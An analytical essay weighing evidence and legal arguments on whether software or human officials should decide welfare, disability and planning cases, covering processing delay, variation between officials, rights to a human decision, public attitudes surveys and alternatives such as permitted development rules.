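*Deter and Deteriorate* (Vethaak, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence on delay from applications in Rotterdam for welfare, the Dutch benefit of last resort. The city assigns applications according to caseworkers' workload, so whether someone gets a fast or slow caseworker is close to random. The average wait was nine weeks. Among people who eventually got the benefit, each extra week of processing led to 0.44 more weeks on it and 0.36 fewer weeks of work over the next two years.

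A longer wait also made some applicants give up, mainly those with better job prospects. Delay had little or no average effect across all applicants, even though it harmed those who stayed in the queue.

*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) found that an extra 2.1 months of processing cut the long-run annual earnings of Americans applying for disability benefits by about 5%.

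But decisions can be slow even when officials exercise little judgement. Rotterdam's caseworkers have almost no discretion over who gets the benefit, yet they often have to wait for documents, such as bank statements or proof of who lives in the household. Software could collect many of these without deciding anything.

Authorities can also pay people while they wait for a decision. From the fifth week, Rotterdam may advance 90% of the expected benefit, and Vethaak and colleagues found that these advances raised later employment and earnings. Delay is therefore a strong argument for faster fact-finding and interim payments, but a weaker one for removing officials from discretionary decisions. It is a stronger argument for automation in planning, because a homeowner cannot build most of an extension while waiting for permission.

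### Like cases and different officials

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls unwanted variability in judgement "noise". In *Using Algorithms in Governance*, a 2023 interview in The Regulatory Review, he compares it to a lottery in which the result of a disability claim depends on the judge.

Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, looked for such differences in a Dutch system that leaves officials unusually little freedom. A doctor records what the applicant can still do. An occupational assessor enters this into software, along with the person's education and skills, and the software lists jobs the person could perform. The assessor strikes out unsuitable jobs, taking account of things the software can't match, such as social skills, and keeps three. The middle wage of the three determines how much the person could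 still earn:

$$\text{degree of disability} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{earnings still possible}}{\text{previous earnings}}\right)\times 100$$

Take a man who earned 3,000 euros a month, and three jobs with the same hours that pay 2,100, 2,000 and 1,900. His degree of disability is 33%, just under the 35% he needs, so he gets nothing. If the assessor decides that he couldn't cope with the angry customers in the best-paid job, the next one on the list might pay 1,800. The middle wage falls to 1,900, his degree of disability rises to 37%, and he gets 28% of his old pay, or 840 euros a month. (The wages are invented, but the thresholds are real.)

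Garcia-Gomez and colleagues estimated what would happen if the agency randomly reassigned applicants to other assessors. Rejected applicants from the highest-paid third would have a 13% chance of getting a benefit. Applicants from the lowest-paid third who had received the full benefit would have a 7% chance of getting less. About a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with another.

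Decisions seem to vary more in systems that leave more to judgement. *Social Security Disability*, a study of American appeals, estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) estimated that the choice of examiner can decide the outcome for about 23% of American applicants.

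In *Butterworth v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government*, the High Court considered a London street where two planning inspectors had reached opposite decisions on roof extensions. Estates Gazette's *The decision in an earlier planning appeal* (2013) explains that under English law a decision maker may disagree with an earlier decision in a similar case, but has to consider the importance of consistency and give reasons. Estates Gazette also reports on a council that refused a scheme because it would harm the town centre's shops, then approved substantially the same scheme a year later without explaining what had changed. A court quashed the permission.

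Software could remove much of this variation, but decisions can be consistent and still wrong. Authorities can also make their officials' decisions more consistent. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, describe how the American agency gave its judges new training, decision-support tools and feedback on common errors from 2010. Around the same time, the share of appeals that succeeded fell by 22 percentage points. If the reforms caused some of that fall, they made judges stricter as well as more consistent. Agreement among judges doesn't show that the lenient ones had been wrong.

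Some of the Dutch variation is not random. Under the formula, a low-paid applicant must be more severely disabled than a well-paid one to get the same degree of benefit, and assessors tended to use their discretion in favour of the low-paid. People who think the formula unfair may welcome this, but it helps only applicants who happen to get a sympathetic assessor, whereas parliament could correct the formula for everyone.

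### A right to a better decision

Officials are also biased, opaque and often wrong. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues from this that people have no general right to have a human decide their case. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, sets out the reasoning and largely agrees with it. Nobody can directly observe how an official reaches a decision, and the state takes many serious steps, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving written reasons. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, requiring a human to decide leads to more mistakes. When software errs, Huq thinks the remedy is better software, because a human reviewer may be no more reliable.

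The argument has become stronger since 2020. Huq was writing mainly about systems that made predictions, whereas current models can read a whole file and write a reasoned decision. A rule that permanently fixes the official's role could deprive people of later improvements. An authority could also benefit from better models by using them to assist officials, but only if the officials add something to the decision. The evidence on how often reviewers miss errors makes this doubtful in many offices.

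A signature from an official who hasn't read the file may be worse than no signature, because it takes time and lets managers present a machine's decision as the official's. An authority that can't afford real review would do better to admit that it has automated the decision, name the person responsible for the system, and provide the safeguards the law requires. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, cites Adam Samaha's defence of some rubber-stamping as a tolerable way to cope with overwork. But if the law requires individual judgement, the proper response to overwork is to hire more officials or change the law.

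In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to the argument that automation would produce better decisions by saying that judging people involves special moral and emotional considerations. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) objects more precisely that the argument for automation assumes we know what "better" means. Cox calls this difficulty normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known.

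Here is how it might arise in planning. An officer has to apply a policy that extensions must "respect" the area. She thinks it 60% likely that the policy puts an unbroken roofline first, in which case approval would be a small mistake, with a cost of 1. She thinks it 40% likely that it puts a family's need for space first, in which case refusal would be a serious mistake, with a cost of 10. Then

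$$\text{expected cost of approving} = 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6, \qquad \text{expected cost of refusing} = 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

The official should approve, although she thinks the reading that favours refusal is more likely to be right. Software built around the more likely reading would refuse every time. Cox argues that developers usually have to fix an objective in advance, and that simply picking one ignores what is at stake if they pick wrongly. A developer could build in the uncertainty, but someone would then have to choose the figures of 60%, 1 and 10 and justify them to the neighbours.

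### Whose reasons, and who has listened?

Pasquale argues that in many cases a human should work out the reasons for a decision. He relies partly on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a minister who had to consider representations on whether to protect land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them. He could have help, but a summary alone gave him only someone else's view. A planning officer who reads only a language model's summary of the neighbours' letters would be in much the same position, at least where the law imposes a similar duty.

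He also argues that a language model can't engage with a case because it only predicts the next word. This is less convincing, because how a system produces an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

The more serious worry is that the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. Cox replies that this is true of careful, honest people too. The uncertain officer's report will probably explain why the family needs the space, but it is unlikely to add that she thought the opposite reading of the policy more probable. Software is easier to check in one respect, because a tester can change a single fact and run the case again to see whether the outcome changes, while an officer would remember the first version. The demand that written reasons match the real ones therefore doesn't clearly favour officials, but the duty to consider does, because the law places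 it on a person.

People also have a claim to a hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats participation, along with legality, reasons and review, as part of what makes state power lawful, however accurate the decisions are. Huq doubts that a human hearing is always more dignified, since an overloaded official may judge someone in minutes or dislike them, while a machine doesn't show contempt. Coglianese (2021) warns against overstating the empathy of existing bureaucracies but accepts that an automated state might have less of it.

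Huq is surely right about some people. A jobseeker might rather type the facts about her debts into a form than tell them to a stranger. But a hearing also requires a listener who can act on what they hear. Current models could do some of this, by asking a follow-up question about a missed meeting and changing the proposed sanction. Objections based only on missing facts would then be much weaker. People would still want a person to listen and take responsibility for the result. That wish may be only a habit, as Huq suggests, but this isn't obvious when someone is about to lose their income.

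### Unforeseen cases and repeated errors

Legislators grant discretion partly because they can't foresee every case. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes experiments by Eric Posner and collaborators on whether human and AI judges follow rules strictly or also respond to fairness and sympathy. In one experiment, Posner and Shivam Saran found that a GPT model decided much as law students did. They concluded that human judges' ability to depart from a rule, which can look like a weakness, is a strength when the rule would produce a bad result (quoted in Norton, 2025).

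The same freedom lets a judge depart from a good rule for a bad reason, and newer models may handle exceptions better. An authority could also set up software to pass unusual cases to an official, but the software must first detect them. A model that reads free text is far more likely to do so than a set of coded rules, though the cases it misses are the ones that most need a person.

Software also repeats its mistakes. Sunstein, who supports wider use of algorithms, accepts in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that they can carry over discrimination from their data or from the outcome they predict. Repeated mistakes also matter for appeals. If two officials each get 5% of cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, but a model that looks at the same case twice will probably make the same mistake again. Fifteen councils using the same tool could also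 all make the same mistakes.

One argument for automation is that repeated errors form a pattern, which makes them easier to find than scattered human errors, and developers can correct them for everyone at once. This is an advantage if someone looks for the pattern and has the power to stop the system. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, weakens the argument because it ran for four years. Officials who follow the same bad instruction also repeat its errors.

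### If the model were more accurate than officials

To test these objections, assume that a council has a model more accurate than its planning officers. The council would first need to know the right answers, and past decisions are a poor source of them. Digital Planning Directory's *The Evidence Loop* describes a district council whose policy on combined homes and workplaces came up in more than 100 inspectors' arguments. More than 75% of the appeals succeeded, apparently because inspectors read the policy more generously than the council did. This doesn't show that the council was wrong three times out of four, because applicants don't challenge every decision they dislike and are presumably more likely to appeal when they expect to win. But a model trained on the council's decisions would learn to be strict, and would score well when tested against them.

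A panel of experienced planners would be a better standard for judging accuracy. In a hypothetical test, three planners separately decide 1,000 old applications from the full files, and they all agree on 850. On those, the model gets 10 wrong and the council's officers get 40 wrong, so the model is clearly more accurate. On the other 150, the planners disagree, so there may be no single correct answer. The model can be more consistent than officers in these cases, but it makes little sense to call it more accurate.

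| Objection | Does it survive a more accurate model? |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Partly, because a test on old cases says little about new kinds of case |
| Reasons that match the decision | Weakly, because officials' reasons may not match either |
| Repeated errors | Yes, though there are fewer of them; all 10 could affect the same kind of household |
| A hearing | Partly, because software can take in facts but can't answer for the result |
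| Democratic authority | Yes, especially in the 150 disputed cases |
| Past decisions as a poor standard | No, if a sound panel supplies the answers |

Democratic authority matters most where good planners disagree, because someone has to choose between a bedroom and a neighbour's light. Even Huq accepts that software may be unsuited to fundamental value choices. Planning officers aren't elected, but they get their powers from a council that voters can remove. Councillors could debate and adopt a model's instructions, including how much lost daylight is acceptable, which would arguably be more democratic than leaving each officer to decide privately. But to determine the outcome of the 150 disputed cases, those instructions would have to be exact enough to amount to a new planning rule.

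### What the public would accept

For *Opbakning til AI i det offentlige afspejler forskelle i danskernes erfaringer*, Sandberg, de Vreese and van Dalen (2026) surveyed 1,300 Danes in December 2025. They asked respondents to imagine applying for permission to add a bathroom to their home, when a human decision takes about 40 days. They also asked about a skin rash and a medical AI available around the clock. For each scenario, respondents marked which functions it would be a good idea to use.

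| Function | Building permit | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chatbot for guidance or symptoms | 86% | 58% |
| Personal assistant | 68% | 38% |
| AI decides at once | 32% | 19% |

The last option was an "immediate and final" decision for the permit, and an immediate diagnosis with an automatic prescription if necessary for the rash. *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*, SDU's English summary, reports these results as a third and a fifth and leaves out the word "final". That word probably lowered support, since many people who would accept a quick answer would still want to appeal. The permit question also mentioned the 40-day wait, which probably raised support. It was about the respondent's own bathroom, and the answers might be different for the house next door.

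Although 70% of respondents thought AI at least as good as people at issuing traffic fines, 52% still wanted a person to make the decision mostly or entirely. That share rose to 93% for taking a child into care against the parents' will. Support for an instant building decision was 11% among people with a negative view of AI and 49% among those with a positive one, but did not differ significantly between generations.

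The British study *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* also found that people prefer that AI advise human decision makers and have considerably less weight in the decision than the humans do.

However, people's sense of fairness depends on more than whether a human takes part. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a UK experiment on systems for processing visa and parking permit applications. They randomly varied several features of the systems to separate their effects. High accuracy, a way to appeal and more transparency all made people see the process as fairer. The experiment found little evidence that human involvement made up for a system's faults, and for parking permits people preferred limited human input to substantial human discretion. These results concern perceived fairness,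 which can differ from actual fairness. The systems were also imaginary, and people receiving real decisions may care more about the result.

### Approving without an official

One compromise is to let software approve applications but send every possible refusal to an official. Estonia did this with its unemployment benefit for three years. A wrong approval cost the state money but gave the applicant no reason to complain.

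A decision about a home extension also affects the people next door. For example, a family may want to add two more storeys at the back of its house. The drawings label the neighbour's nearest window as a second living room window, when it is the only window in her kitchen. Based on the drawings, the extension meets the daylight guideline for living rooms with two windows, so the software approves it. An officer on a site visit might have seen that the window was in the kitchen.

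If the software had indicated refusal, an officer would have reviewed the case, and the family could then have appealed to an inspector. The family's side can be considered up to three times, but the neighbour's only once, and she can't appeal against the approval. Kaminer's *Informal Policy* describes the same imbalance in Scotland. Automating only approvals protects the applicant, but in planning the person who stands to lose is often someone else.

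In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 planning applications should be refused, and the software wrongly approves 20 of those 100. Having an officer review every refusal would not help the neighbours in those 20 cases, because the software approved them. The council could also send an officer every application that receives an objection. That would help, but the council would have to wait for the consultation to finish, which would rule out the near-instant decisions the government wants. It would also miss a neighbour who could not object because they were in hospital when the letter came.

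Officials also fail neighbours. In *London Borough of Haringey (23 016 137)* (2024), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman found no evidence that the council had considered an objection about a key planning issue when it approved changes to a development next to the complainant's home. Software could easily prevent that fault by listing every objection in the planning report, but it would be harder to tell whether the objections influenced the decision.

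In employment services, approving one person can also harm others. When software gives one jobseeker the last place on a coaching course, it in effect turns down everyone still waiting.

### A human on request, or only for larger matters

Another option is to automate decisions but give people the right to have a person decide instead. Pasquale accepts automated decisions in simple, low-stakes cases if people can appeal to a person who is reasonably close at hand and can act soon. An appeal that takes six months would not meet that condition.

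Applicants could also choose between the software and an official at the start. If 32% of Danish applicants chose the instant decision, the building office would have a third fewer cases, so the other 68% would probably wait less than 40 days. But in planning, an applicant who chose the software would also be choosing it for the neighbour, so both would need the right to ask for an official. In benefit cases, the authority could keep paying until the official has decided, because otherwise only people with savings could afford to ask for one.

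One option is to automate only low-stakes decisions. Pasquale's examples are a fishing licence and a fine for a driver filmed going through a red light. He thinks such cases are relatively rare in administration, because most decisions need some explanation. A decision suited to automation must also be simple as well as low-stakes. Whether a garden wall suits a historic street matters little to most people but is not simple to decide. A missed appointment may be simple to record, but the sanction can cost someone a month's rent. Officials may also misjudge the stakes for people unlike themselves, which is one reason to ask recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI that led its researchers to call for vulnerable groups to take part in developing public systems.

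### Changing the law instead

A legislature can also remove the need for a discretionary decision. England already does this through permitted development, a national permission in advance for certain kinds of work. The 2015 order allows many owners of terraced houses to enlarge the roof by up to 40 cubic metres, subject to conditions on matters such as side windows. A rear dormer five metres wide, 2.4 metres high and 3.5 metres deep adds about 21 cubic metres, if it is shaped like a wedge:

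$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 \times 2.4 \times 3.5 = 21$$

If the dormer meets the other conditions, the owner needs no planning application. A short program could check the measurements, but a builder could also check them with a tape measure.

The economists Coelho et al. (2016) argue in *The political economy of housing in England* that granting permission case by case is one of the features likely to worsen England's housing shortage, because existing homeowners have too much influence over the decisions. General rules would reduce that influence. A writer in RIBA Journal is sympathetic to extending permitted development to reduce the load on planning departments, and wonders why some councils approve so many more projects than others.

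Fixed limits don't always match the harm a building does. A dormer of 39 cubic metres may spoil a neighbour's garden, while one of 41 harms nobody. The owner of the larger dormer can still apply for planning permission, but the neighbour of the smaller one has no say. She loses out just as she would under approvals-only software, but she could have read the rule before she bought her house, and she can ask her member of parliament to change it. This makes fixed limits a better answer to the argument from democracy than any model's instructions would be, unless the council published those instructions and applied them as strictly as a rule.

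Permitted development works because it covers only some cases. The allowance for roof extensions doesn't apply in conservation areas, so an officer still has to decide whether a couple's dormer there suits the street. Fewer decisions in employment services would fit this approach. A law could give everyone coaching after three months without work. This would be easy to apply and need no score, but money would also go to coaching an accountant who was about to find a job, while a cleaner who has never written a CV would wait three months for help.
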